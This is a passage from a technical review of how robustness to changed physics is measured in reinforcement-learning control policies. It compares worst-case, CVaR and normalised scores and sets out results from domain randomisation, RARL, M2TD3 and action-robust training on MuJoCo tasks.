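If the tester considers only factors from 0.75 to 1.25, A has both the higher mean (3,200 against B's 2,267) and the higher worst case (3,000 against 2,200). The policies and their returns at each mass are unchanged. B's advantage disappears because the range no longer includes the masses at which A fails.

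The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst fraction of results, so it lies between the mean and the worst case. Over the worst 60% of settings, here the lowest three, A averages 1,800 and B averages 2,067. Over the worst 80%, both average 2,100, and A scores higher only when the fraction is larger than that. *EPOpt* (2016) uses CVaR as a training objective and describes it as a softer version of worst-case optimisation. *EPOpt* ranks individual simulated runs rather than the average for each setting, so an unlucky run at a harmless mass can also count among the worst.

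Another approach reports how performance falls with distance from the default. In their mass-and-friction grid, Chen and colleagues define ρ-robustness as the lowest average return among the cells exactly ρ steps from the centre:

ρ-robustness = min of R over all cells at distance ρ.

The distance ρ is the larger of the two displacements, in mass and in friction, counted in grid steps. One step in the grid is 16% of the default, so ρ = 2 includes a robot with 32% more mass and normal friction as well as one with both 32% higher. In the five-mass example, A scores 3,600, 3,000 and 1,200 at distances 0, 1 and 2, while B scores 2,400, 2,200 and 2,000. A leads at distances 0 and 1 but falls behind at 2, which a single mean or minimum can't show. Each score covers only the cells at exactly that distance, so scores can rise again further out.

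The share of nominal return that a policy keeps is a common way to summarise the same data, but it favours policies with low nominal returns. At half the mass, A keeps 33% and B keeps 83%. At a factor of 0.75, A keeps 83% and B keeps 92%, even though A earns 800 points more. The percentage is also meaningless when returns are near zero or negative, which can happen in HalfCheetah and Ant.

Returns from different tasks have different scales, so a benchmark that averages across tasks has to normalise them. Zouitine and colleagues use

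(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|,

where v is the method's score, v_TD3 the score of TD3 with nominal training, and v_M2TD3 that of M2TD3. Nominal training gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1, provided M2TD3 did better. The size of the gap between these two methods therefore sets the unit. Suppose TD3's worst-case return is 1,000 and M2TD3's is 2,000. A then scores 0.2 and B scores 1. If M2TD3 had reached only 1,100, A would score 2 and B 10. A task on which the two reference methods hardly differ can thus dominate an average over tasks, and noise in the references grows along with the scores.

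A success rate is the fraction of episodes that meet some criterion, such as staying upright to the end or putting an object in its place. It is easier to interpret than a return, but the choice of threshold can change which policy scores higher. If success means an average return of at least 1,900, B succeeds at all five masses and A at three. With a threshold of 2,500, A still succeeds at three and B at none.

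All these scores reflect both the policy's weaknesses and the robot's physical limits. To separate the two, a tester can train a specialist policy at each setting and measure how far the frozen policy falls short of it. Tanabe and colleagues mention methods that train a policy to minimise the largest such gap, which makes it less cautious than optimising the worst-case return does. Testing this way requires much more training, as a grid of 100 cells would need 100 specialists. A badly trained specialist would also make the policy under test look better than it is.

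### A fixed change and a moving one

The objective of robust training corresponds to the worst-case score. It is

max over π of min over θ in Θ of J(π, θ),

where Θ is the uncertainty set. For each policy, find the parameters at which it does worst, then choose the policy whose worst result is best. Domain randomisation with uniform sampling maximises the average of J(π, θ) over Θ instead. If A and B were the only candidates, domain randomisation would pick A and the robust objective would pick B.

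In this formula, θ stays constant throughout an episode. Tanabe and colleagues give two cases where this is realistic. In the first, mass-produced robot arms differ slightly from each other, so each has its own fixed θ. In the second, a single arm ages too slowly to change noticeably within an episode.

Much of the theory behind robust methods allows something stronger, an adversary that picks new parameters at every step after seeing the state. Its worst case can never be milder than the fixed one, because the adversary is free to choose the same value each time. It can be far more severe. Such an adversary could add weight to a leg as the robot lifts it and remove the weight as the foot comes down, which no real payload does. The RRLS team discuss this problem in a companion paper. There, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, use a pendulum whose mass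 and rod length may jump at each step regardless of their previous values. They argue that training against such jumps produces overly conservative policies. Their alternative limits the speed of change,

‖θ_(t+1) − θ_t‖ ≤ L,

which suits gradual wear. With L = 0 the parameters never move during an episode, and with L as large as the whole set the adversary has its full freedom back.

A grid of fixed values can't cover disturbances that change over time, because there are too many possible sequences, so researchers use a trained adversary instead. *UACER* and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) each report a sweep and a second test, in which a new adversary learns to defeat the frozen policy. The adversary may not find the worst sequence of disturbances, so the resulting return is an optimistic estimate of the worst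 case, and a poorly trained adversary makes a fragile policy look robust. In a test of this kind, Tanabe and colleagues repeat the adversary's training three times for each policy.

Testing each policy against the adversary it trained with is less informative. RRLS offers this option, but Zouitine and colleagues warn that when they compared two methods this way, the results didn't show which was better, because the two adversaries had different powers.

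### What can distort a score

Researchers usually choose the range on which they test their own method, and that choice can greatly affect the score. This can happen even in good faith, since a method designed for large changes invites a test with large changes. Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3 on two versions of their Hopper friction scenario, one with an upper limit of 3.0 and one with 2.0, training it separately on each. Its worst-case return was about 620 on the wider range and 2,880 on the narrower one. Reusing someone else's ranges, as Herremans and colleagues did with Pinto's parameters, prevents researchers from tailoring the test to their method, although the borrowed range may have little to do with any real robot. Publishing the full curve helps more, because readers can then apply the range they care about.

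Using only a few training seeds is a separate weakness. Running more episodes measures each trained policy more precisely, but it doesn't show what another training run would produce. If results are normally distributed across seeds, the usual 95% confidence interval for a method's average extends about 1.6 standard deviations either way with four seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Chen and colleagues used four seeds in their mass-and-friction test. Even with ten, Zouitine and colleagues found that results in many environments varied too much to support statistical conclusions.

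The worst-case score also depends on how the tester combines seeds. Suppose one method is trained twice, and the first policy earns 500 with a light torso and 3,000 with a heavy one, while the second does the reverse. Each policy's worst case is 500, so the average worst case is 500. Averaging the two curves first gives 1,750 at both masses, and therefore a worst case of 1,750, which neither policy achieves. Tanabe and colleagues' tables use the first calculation, while their plots mark the lowest point of the averaged curve, so the two can differ without either being wrong.

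The minimum over many cells has a further bias because each cell's average is only an estimate. Suppose a policy's true average return is 2,000 in every cell, so the true worst case is also 2,000, and single episodes vary around it normally with a standard deviation of 500. With many cells, the lowest measured average will nearly always be below 2,000, because at least one cell's episodes will average low by chance. How far below it falls on average depends on the number of cells and the number of episodes run in each.

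| Cells in the grid | 5 episodes per cell | 30 episodes per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,660 | 1,860 |
| 100 | 1,440 | 1,770 |
| 1,000 | 1,280 | 1,700 |

In this case, a three-parameter test with five episodes per cell would show a 36% loss for a policy that lost nothing. This bias is larger for erratic policies than for steady ones, and worst-case scores from grids of different sizes aren't comparable. ρ-robustness has a mild form of the same problem, since the ring at distance 5 contains 40 cells and the ring at distance 1 only eight. A tester can remove the bias from the lowest-scoring cell's result by rerunning that cell with fresh episodes and reporting only those.

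Coarse grids err in the other direction, because the true worst value may lie between two tested ones. Every grid test assumes that return changes gradually as a parameter changes. Xu and colleagues state this as a hypothesis that the difference in return between two settings is at most a constant L times the distance between them. (This L is unrelated to the adversary's speed limit.) The hypothesis is less useful when L is large. For example, the low-gain pendulum controller earns the full 1,000 points up to about 1.27 kg but has lost a third of them by 1.3 kg. Testing only the two ends of a range can also miss the worst value. When Tanabe and colleagues trained on HalfCheetah's friction range, the worst value moved between 0.1, about 0.5 and 4.0 during training.

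The reward may also change with the physics. Tanabe and colleagues allow for this by writing it as r_ω, where ω stands for the physical parameters. Ant's reward includes a penalty for contact forces, so a heavier Ant can lose points for pressing harder on the floor even if it walks just as well. The default settings cap that penalty at roughly 40 points per episode, but other terms can matter more. HalfCheetah's reward subtracts 0.1‖a‖² per step, where a is the action. If a test halves the strength of its motors, the policy must double its commands to produce the same torques, which quadruples the penalty for the same movement. The rule that ends an episode causes a similar problem when a test changes the robot's size. A Hopper with a shorter leg starts closer to the height of 0.7 at which the simulator counts it as fallen, so it may lose its survival bonus after a dip that the original robot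 would have survived. The total return adds together distance travelled, time upright and effort, so reporting them separately would show which of them changed.

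## How much do policies trained under fixed physics lose?

Policies trained under fixed physics can lose anything from almost none to most of their performance when the physics changes. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) reports losses between these extremes for policies trained with SAC on six simulated standing, walking and running tasks. On average, the policies lost 6 to 10% of their return when the robots' weight changed by a quarter, and 27 to 30% when it changed by half. Averages like these can hide large differences between tasks, as tests in 2018 and 2019 showed.

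### Fixed, random and extreme physics

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) built three versions of each of six tasks. The tasks are four classic control problems (CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum) and OpenAI's Roboschool versions of Hopper and HalfCheetah. The Roboschool versions differ from the MuJoCo tasks they are based on, so the percentages below don't carry over exactly to MuJoCo.

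Version D (deterministic) keeps every physical parameter at its default. Version R (random) draws new values for each episode from a range around the default. Version E (extreme) draws them from two intervals, one on each side of the R range. The values for Hopper are as follows.

| Parameter | D | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
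| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

In E, all three parameters lie outside the R range at once, so an episode can combine weak motors with a heavy torso.

Training in each version and testing in each gives nine train-test pairs. DR, for example, means training on D and testing on R. Packer and colleagues measured the share of episodes in which the agent reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres for Hopper or balancing for at least 195 of 200 steps for CartPole. They preferred this to the return because a heavier torso changes the energy cost in Roboschool's reward, but leaves the 20 metres as they were. They condensed the nine success rates into three scores:

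Default = DD

Interpolation = RR

Extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3).

Only DR and DE show how much a policy trained under fixed physics loses when the physics change. Interpolation and the RE part of Extrapolation use policies trained on varied physics, so the gap between Default and Interpolation does not measure this loss. Packer and colleagues write that policies trained on D usually did significantly worse in R and worse still in E, but their tables give DR and DE only as part of the combined Extrapolation score.

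The comparison included two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, which improve a policy using the episodes it has just completed. EPOpt-PPO adds the EPOpt objective to PPO, so after an initial phase it learns only from the worst tenth of its episodes. Each policy trained for 15,000 episodes and then ran for 1,000 test episodes. The table gives average success rates for feed-forward networks.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
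|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.14% | 76.63% | 63.72% |
| PPO | 78.22% | 70.57% | 48.37% |
| EPOpt-PPO | 85.40% | 85.15% | 59.26% |
| PPO without Pendulum | 93.9% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| EPOpt-PPO without Pendulum | 82.5% | 86.7% | 60.2% |

The last two rows leave out Pendulum because PPO never learned it, scoring 0% even with default physics. Changed parameters did not cause this failure, but it lowers all three of PPO's averages. It also explains most of EPOpt-PPO's lead in Extrapolation, which shrinks from 11 points to 2 without Pendulum.

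The individual tasks differ far more than the averages do. On CartPole, A2C scored 100% for Interpolation and 93.63% for Extrapolation. The Extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates, so each must be at least 82%. On Hopper, PPO scored 85.54% for Default, 39.68% for Interpolation and 10.36% for Extrapolation. A smaller change in physics doesn't explain CartPole's higher scores, since its R range lets the pole's mass rise to five times the default, while Hopper's torso density varies by at most a quarter. CartPole has discrete actions and Hopper has continuous ones, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to tell whether that matters.

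Bigger changes aren't always harder, either. On MountainCar, where a car must get up a hill, PPO scored 84.12% for Interpolation and 90.21% for Extrapolation. Packer and colleagues attributed the higher Extrapolation score to the many settings in E where a stronger push gets the car to the top easily.

### Training on varied physics

Training on varied parameters was often enough for policies to do well on similar parameters, without any special mechanism for robustness. PPO policies trained on R succeeded in 95.02% of HalfCheetah's R episodes, almost matching the 96.62% that D-trained policies achieved with the default physics. Videos show that training on R or E changed HalfCheetah's gait. The robot leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer strides, which made it slower but harder to knock over, and it could recover after landing on its face.

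Training on R doesn't always work. PPO policies trained on R scored 39.68% on Hopper, while EPOpt-PPO reached 80.78% in the same test. Most of the altered Hoppers must therefore have been physically able to cover the distance, but PPO failed to find a policy that made them do so.

EPOpt improved PPO's results on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Pendulum, the three tasks with continuous actions, and gave worse results overall on the other three. With A2C, it mostly failed to train, with an average Default score of 2.46%. Packer and colleagues conclude that EPOpt needs a continuous action space. The evidence is weak because it rests on six tasks, and one of the three successes was on the task that plain PPO couldn't learn.

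The study also tested RL², which is meant to produce a policy that adapts to the physics it meets. Its network keeps its memory across two episodes with the same physics parameters, so it could in principle identify the physics in the first episode and use that knowledge in the second. With A2C it averaged 45.79% for Default, 46.32% for Interpolation and 33.54% for Extrapolation, and with PPO it did worse. Shortening the memory to a single episode raised the A2C version's Interpolation score to 65.19%, so the longer memory evidently made training harder. Because RL² often failed even with default physics, these results are not a fair test of whether it can adapt to new physics.

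### Ranges chosen to cause failure

The main objection to these results is that Packer and colleagues chose the parameter ranges by hand so that a policy trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E. The average drop partly reflects that choice, so it can't be used to estimate how fragile trained policies are in general.

The differences between tasks are harder to dismiss. A2C's CartPole policies passed a test that its designers expected them to fail, so the choice of ranges didn't determine every result. The algorithms faced the same ranges, so comparisons between them are fair. HalfCheetah's 95.02% shows that one policy can handle nearly all of R, so if a D-trained policy fails often there, the robot's physical limits don't explain the failures.

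The ranges in R are also plausible for a real robot. Hopper's motors lose at most 20% of their power and its torso becomes at most 25% denser, changes that wear or a payload could cause.

### Does a high training return predict robustness?

Zhao and colleagues tested policies on the MuJoCo tasks. They varied the cart and pole masses of a single and a double inverted pendulum, varied body mass, friction and gravity for HalfCheetah, and added a horizontal wind for Hopper and Walker2d. They trained 12 policies for each combination of task and training method, and averaged over 20 episodes in each test condition. They drew the parameters for each test episode from a normal distribution around the defaults, using a wider spread for larger shifts.

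PPO's average return on Walker2d fell from 3,725 with no shift to 3,229 at a spread of 0.2 (a 13% loss) and 2,462 at 0.4 (a 34% loss). Because many random draws land near the default, these averages understate the loss at the edges of the distribution. Training on varied parameters gave returns of 2,985 at a test spread of 0.2 and 2,468 at 0.4, no better than standard training. But on HalfCheetah it doubled the overall robustness score, which adds up the returns at successive spreads, so both a high starting return and a slow decline raise it.

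None of three standard algorithms, PPO, TRPO and DDPG, was the most robust on every task. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether training return, the usual basis for choosing an algorithm, predicts robustness. They compared seven variants of PPO, some with smaller networks and some with changes to the training objective. On four of the five tasks, variants with a higher training return tended to have a lower robustness score under changed parameters.

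| Task | Correlation between training return and robustness to changed parameters |
|---|---|
| Walker2d | −0.424 |
| Hopper | −0.415 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.477 |
| Inverted pendulum | −0.630 |
| Inverted double pendulum | +0.324 |

The proposed explanation for this loss is overfitting. On Walker2d, training return and robustness first rose together, but with more training the policies overfit to the default conditions. The results for smaller networks fit this explanation. Reducing each hidden layer from 64 units to 16 raised the average robustness score on all five tasks, and so did adding a bonus for varied actions.

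The correlations in the table are weak evidence because none is significant at the 5% level. With only seven variants, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be significant. Some of the correlations for noise meet this threshold, such as −0.946 for noisy observations on HalfCheetah.

Training return can also understate how well a policy performs. PPO's policies on Walker2d averaged 3,129 in training but more than 3,600 when tested under the same physics, probably because PPO adds random exploration to its actions while it learns. A variant that explores more can therefore have a low training return and still produce a good policy. Part of the negative correlation may come from this rather than from overfitting. The results still support the weaker conclusion that training return is an unreliable guide to which policy will cope best with a changed robot.

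### Measurements of newer algorithms

Newer standard algorithms still lose performance when the physics change, and the published figures don't clearly show that the typical loss has shrunk. These figures can't establish a trend because the tasks, parameter ranges and scores differ from those used in 2018 and 2019. Establishing one would require running old and new algorithms in the same test.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues, 2021) tested SAC on five MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds each. The Hopper policies earned a high return with default friction and significantly less with lower friction, even though SAC's built-in bonus for varied actions, like the one that helped in Zhao and colleagues' tests, might be expected to make it do better than PPO. The paper uses this result to illustrate its opening premise that learned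 control policies tend to be "quite brittle".

The 2025 measurements at the start of this section used 20 seeds per task. They give the following averages for plain SAC.

| Body weight relative to default | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of return kept | 69.7% | 89.6% | 94.4% | 73.2% |

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* calls this a change in mass, but describes scaling the gravity on the robot's body. That makes the robot heavier but, unlike a real load, doesn't make its limbs harder to accelerate. The average also doesn't show whether all six robots lost about a quarter of their return at the highest weight or a few lost far more than the rest.

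The same SAC policies kept 89.1% of their return when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 disturbed every action, so a steady 50% change in weight did more damage than this noise. Zhao and colleagues found a much larger loss from noise in Walker2d, where action noise of 0.4 cut PPO's return by 75%. Neither result shows which kind of disturbance is worse, because noise levels and weight changes have no common scale.

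Results from 2026 fall in a similar range. *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026) trained SAC with four exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for trying unfamiliar behaviour. It then tested the policies on three Control Suite tasks with gravity or mass multiplied by 1.5, or friction or damping doubled. Policies kept 69.4% to 82.3% of their return on average, depending on the bonus. The test used four seeds and didn't include plain SAC, so it can't show whether the bonuses helped. In one case, the simulated cheetah got a higher return with 50% extra mass than with its normal mass.

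Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, report a sharper decline. They varied Walker2d's mass, inertia, friction and motor torque separately, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the default, and found that PPO's return collapsed outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2.

Another test used a simulated quadrotor drone carrying a load on a cable. With a heavier load, a longer cable and disturbances twice as strong, the PPO policy's average tracking error rose from 7.5 to 18.2 cm, and the drone crashed in 40% of episodes. The error figure leaves out the crashes, so it understates how much performance fell. A policy trained with the paper's robust method never crashed in the same conditions, which shows that the drone could still fly the course.

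In their RobustRLlib comparison, Chen and colleagues likewise found that the scores of standard algorithms fell as shifts grew, although robust methods declined too.

Some standard policies hold up well. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes PPO and TRPO as "surprisingly stable" under changes in mass, friction and gravity, and suggests that the reason is the well-tuned code of the Stable-Baselines3 library. If so, some of the fragility in older results may have come from poor implementations. Another possible reason is that these policies had lower returns to begin with. PPO's return on HalfCheetah was only about 2,400 with default physics, against 4,126 for the paper's own method, and a slow gait may tolerate a heavier body better than a fast one.

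PPO policies trained with nominal dynamics showed no measurable loss in *SmallSatSim* (2026), a simulator for robots in microgravity. They succeeded in every test episode, including those that combined altered thrusters with outside disturbances. SAC policies succeeded in 88.0% of the combined tests, and training on randomised dynamics raised that to 96.6%. However, a free-floating robot can't fall over, and the risk of falling is what makes Hopper and Walker2d so sensitive to a change in mass.

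## Do methods built for robustness hold up better?

Robust training methods tend to earn more reward than standard ones when the physics changes, but the size of the advantage varies widely between tasks. In some tests, part of the advantage comes from training on the same parameter values that the test uses.

### Four ways to train for changed physics

Domain randomisation redraws the physical parameters for each training episode without changing the learning algorithm. Suppose the pendulum's mass is drawn uniformly between 1 and 2 kg. The controller with k_p = 12 now drops the pendulum in nearly three quarters of the episodes, while the one with k_p = 30 never does, so training tends to favour the higher gain.

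Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) keeps the physical parameters at their defaults and adds a second learning agent, the adversary, which pushes on the robot. In Hopper it applies a force to the foot, and in HalfCheetah it pushes on the torso and both feet. Its reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. Since a wrong mass acts on the robot like an extra force, Pinto and colleagues expected that a policy able to withstand the worst pushes would also cope with a changed mass or floor. Training alternates between two phases:

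1. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes with both agents acting, and update the robot's policy for several rounds to raise its return.
2. Hold the robot's policy fixed and update the adversary for several rounds to lower that return.

The adversary must keep learning, or the robot could overfit to one pattern of pushes. A cap on the adversary's force sets the difficulty. A cap of zero gives standard training, while one that is too high makes learning unstable or the task impossible. Some of the pushes the adversary learns closely resemble changed physics. For instance, when the Hopper's foot is on the ground, the adversary pushes upward, which reduces the friction under the foot.

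M2TD3 searches directly for the worst physical parameters. It extends TD3, which trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates the expected return after taking action a in state s. M2TD3 also gives the critic the physical parameters θ, so the critic estimates Q(s, a, θ). An adversary moves θ within the uncertainty set to lower this estimate, and the policy then changes its actions to raise the estimate at those values of θ. Repeating the two updates pushes the policy towards the best worst-case return. The search can miss the worst θ if the critic is inaccurate, or by settling on one that is only worse than its neighbours.

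Action-robust training, which Tessler, Efroni and Mannor proposed in 2019, gives the adversary a share of the controls. If the policy chooses action a and the adversary chooses ā, the robot executes

α·a + (1 − α)·ā.

With α = 0.9, if the policy outputs a torque of 1 and the adversary outputs −1, the applied torque is 0.8. This resembles a motor that has lost a fifth of its strength, except that the adversary can change its action at every step. As in RARL, masses and friction never change during training.

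### RARL against its own base algorithm

Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with TRPO, the standard algorithm they also used to update both of RARL's agents. They trained 50 policies for each task from different seeds, far more than most later studies, because training on a task such as Walker2d often fails to produce a stable gait.

They then varied the pole's mass in InvertedPendulum and the torso's mass in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They also varied friction for the last three robots, and mass and friction together for Hopper and HalfCheetah. They left out Swimmer, a three-link swimming robot, because these changes hardly affected it. TRPO's return fell significantly when friction differed from its training value, while RARL's held up better. RARL also scored higher at most combinations of mass and friction. The paper presents these results as plots, so the exact size of RARL's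 advantage is hard to state.

It does give figures for the default physics. These are the average returns of the best policy that each method produced.

| Task | TRPO | RARL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 | +7% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1% |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 | −1% |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 | +8% |

RARL therefore gained robustness with almost no loss of return in the nominal environment. The best of 50 policies overstates typical performance, but RARL's mean over all 50 was also higher on the four harder tasks. This makes the sweeps slightly harder to interpret. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, RARL already had a higher return before the mass changed, so part of its lead at other masses may reflect that initial advantage.

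### The four families on the same tasks

In 2024, Zouitine and colleagues tested all four families on their RRLS suite, using TD3 as both the base algorithm and the baseline. They used the hardest version of each of five tasks, in which three parameters vary, and trained each method for five million steps. Each cell below gives the lowest average return at any point in the grid of parameter values, followed by the mean over the whole grid.

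| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | HumanoidStandup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −124 / 2,600 | −546 / 2,351 | 69 / 733 | 114 / 2,965 | 64,577 / 100,533 |
| Domain randomisation | 20 / 7,501 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 245 / 1,688 | 1,318 / 4,611 | 64,887 / 110,940 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 / 5,577 | 2,032 / 4,001 | 274 / 1,193 | 2,214 / 4,311 | 71,901 / 109,598 |
| RARL | 960 / 4,651 | −212 / 207 | 170 / 276 | 360 / 2,493 | 67,822 / 104,765 |
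| Action-robust | −745 / 4,198 | −819 / 1,389 | 6 / 340 | 16 / 1,501 | 48,318 / 92,972 |

Each of the two leading methods did best on the quantity it optimises. Domain randomisation had the highest mean score on every task, and M2TD3 had the highest worst-case score on all but HalfCheetah. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is so well balanced that preparing for the worst case matters less. Such preparation also matters less because a stumble doesn't end the episode.

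M2TD3's worst-case advantage over domain randomisation is uncertain on most tasks because results vary widely between seeds. On Walker the gap is about 900, but the standard deviations are 1,330 for M2TD3 and 778 for domain randomisation, so with ten seeds it could be chance. The gap is clearly larger than the noise only on Ant. Domain randomisation has clearly better mean performance on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

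A method can also beat TD3 in some of these tests and still do badly. A Hopper that only stands upright scores about 1,000, so M2TD3's worst-case score of 274 means the robot fell early. None of the five methods could handle the hardest version of Hopper, and possibly no policy could, because the friction coefficient goes as low as 0.1.

RARL did much worse here than in the original study. Its worst case was better than TD3's on every task, but its mean was lower on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Zouitine and colleagues treat this as an example of a robust algorithm whose policies may have little practical use. The change of base algorithm and the very wide parameter ranges may both have contributed to the weaker results. RARL also learned slowly, and on Walker its return levelled off only towards the end of the five million steps, so some of the deficit may be due to unfinished training.

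Action-robust training performed worse than TD3 in the worst case on all five tasks. Its average score was −0.58 on the normalised scale, where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. Most of that shortfall comes from HumanoidStandup, in which a humanoid must get up from the floor. TD3 and M2TD3 differ by only about 11% on this task, so normalising magnifies the shortfall, giving a score of −2.22. Without HumanoidStandup, the average would be about −0.18, still below TD3.

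For Robust Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues tested a different group of robust algorithms and plotted the results as learning curves. OMPO, which is meant to cope with changing dynamics, did significantly worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied, and on Hopper when the lengths of the torso and foot varied. The researchers ran no standard algorithm in those two tests, so the curves don't show whether OMPO is less vulnerable than PPO. They also compared three robust methods on robot-arm tasks in which, for example, the distance to a door and the height of its handle changed together. RSC, which rewrites its training data to break such misleading correlations, performed more steadily than the other two. In all these tests, the disturbances were also active during training.

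The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes both suites as new and not yet widely used. Most available comparisons on them come from the teams that wrote the suites.

### Twenty algorithms in RobustRLlib

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a much broader comparison of 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms from their RobustRLlib library. They ran the algorithms on 220 perturbation configurations, each of which is one specific change to one task, such as Hopper with gravity at 1.2 times its default.

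Eight of the algorithms learn online, by acting in the simulator. Two of these, PPO and SAC, are standard algorithms, and the other six are robust methods, including domain randomisation built on SAC (DR-SAC) and RARL built on PPO and on TRPO. The other twelve algorithms learn offline, from a fixed dataset of about a million recorded steps for each task. Each group has its own 110 configurations, so no algorithm is tested on all 220. In each group, 72 of the 110 configurations use Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d, and the rest use tasks such as steering through a maze, driving a racing car and opening a door with a robotic hand.

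Chen and colleagues use the usual training procedure and budget for almost every algorithm. They train each one with five seeds, freeze the resulting policies, and run every policy for 20 episodes per configuration. They sort the configurations into four levels, from Q1 (mild) to Q4 (strong). The table gives three examples from the online tasks.

| Level | Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d: gravity, body shape or motor strength | Reaching with a robot arm: motor strength | Maze: dry friction |
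|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | × 0.9 or 1.1 | × 0.4 | 10 N |
| Q2 | × 0.8 or 1.2 | × 0.2 | 20 N |
| Q3 | × 0.7 or 1.3 | × 0.1 | 30 N |
| Q4 | × 0.6 or 1.4 | × 2 | 40 N |

On the three walking and running tasks, the levels are evenly spaced and only one property changes at a time. On the other tasks, the order of the levels is mostly not a measure of severity. The robot arm's motors lose 60% of their strength at the "mildest" level, and in the maze one set of levels is four different attacks on the controls, which have no natural order. A pooled Q1 score therefore mixes small changes with severe ones.

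To combine tasks, Chen and colleagues convert each average return R to a score

S = 100 · (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

For the walking and running tasks, R_min is the return of a policy that acts at random, and R_max is the return of an expert policy. On Hopper these are −20 and 3,234, so a return of about 1,607 scores 50. One point equals roughly 33 units of return on Hopper and 124 on HalfCheetah. Each task counts equally in the overall average.

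The robust algorithms scored higher at all four levels, by 10.3 points at Q1 and 5.1 at Q4. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew.

The robust group lost 5.2 more points than the standard group between Q1 and Q4, so its lead shrank, which one would not expect if robust policies declined more slowly. The two groups may have declined by the same proportion, because if each kept about half of its Q1 score, the gap between them would also halve. The four levels leave out the default physics, so the robust algorithms may already have had some of their 10.3-point lead there. The result is good evidence that these algorithms score higher under changed physics, but it doesn't show that they keep a larger share of their original score.

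The pooled lead also depends on which standard algorithm each robust method builds on, so Chen and colleagues report a second figure, the gain over the method's own base algorithm. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Family | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over the average of all six standard algorithms | Methods with a matching base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, altered training environment (domain randomisation, RARL) | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 | 2 |
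| Online, altered learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 | 3 |
| Offline, altered learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 | 1 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 | 1 |
| Offline, generated futures | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 | 3 |

The three methods in the last row all learn a model that generates possible futures and build on the same standard algorithm, IQL. They beat the standard average by 9.8 points, but 7.3 of those points are IQL's lead over that average. Their lead over IQL itself is only 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. For the online families, where both intervals lie well above zero, the robust method explains more than half of the lead.

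Even the matched comparisons sometimes differ in training length or memory. ATLA and ATLA-SA, two of the three online methods with an altered learning rule, train for about five million steps, while PPO, the method they build on, trains for two million. Chen and colleagues kept these training lengths because the original ATLA study used them. ATLA-SA's network also has a memory of the last 100 steps, so it could detect a change from the robot's recent motion, which plain PPO can't do. Longer training or memory may account for some of the 5.5 points.

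The 6.6 for altered training environments is an average of two methods, presumably DR-SAC and RARL-PPO, since TRPO is not among the six standard algorithms. Chen and colleagues plot each method separately but give a number only for the family. They name DR-SAC as an example of the online methods that did best under changed dynamics, and it also scored highest under dynamics shifts in a separate set of tests on Hopper. These results don't show that domain randomisation works better than adversarial training, because DR-SAC also benefits from being built on SAC, and algorithms of SAC's type generally scored higher than those of PPO's type on the walking and running tasks. To settle the question, RARL and domain randomisation would have to be tested on the same base algorithm, as in RRLS, but with RobustRLlib's narrower ranges.

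The library contains neither M2TD3 nor action-robust training. Its scores are averages over configurations, so they would not show the benefit of a method that gives up some average return to protect its worst case.

### Adding robustness after training

All the methods so far build robustness in during training. Herremans and colleagues instead take a policy that has finished training in the nominal environment and make its decisions more cautious while it runs. Their base algorithm, MBPO, learns a model that predicts the next state and reward, as well as a policy. At every step of the test, their method uses that model to plan:

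1. Predict where a candidate sequence of actions would lead.
2. Shift each predicted state, by no more than a radius r, in the direction that most lowers its estimated value.
3. Prefer the actions that still do well after these unfavourable shifts, and carry out the first of them.

MBPO learns several models, and the planner stops looking ahead where their predictions differ, because those predictions are unreliable. On Reacher, the simulated arm, planning without this safeguard performed worse than the original policy.

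With the safeguard, the method reduced the loss of return in every sweep on Hopper and Reacher. Herremans and colleagues also ran the planner without the unfavourable shifts to check whether extra planning alone explained the gain. Ordinary planning helped considerably on Reacher, but in many of the other tests only the pessimistic version, which includes the shifts, helped.

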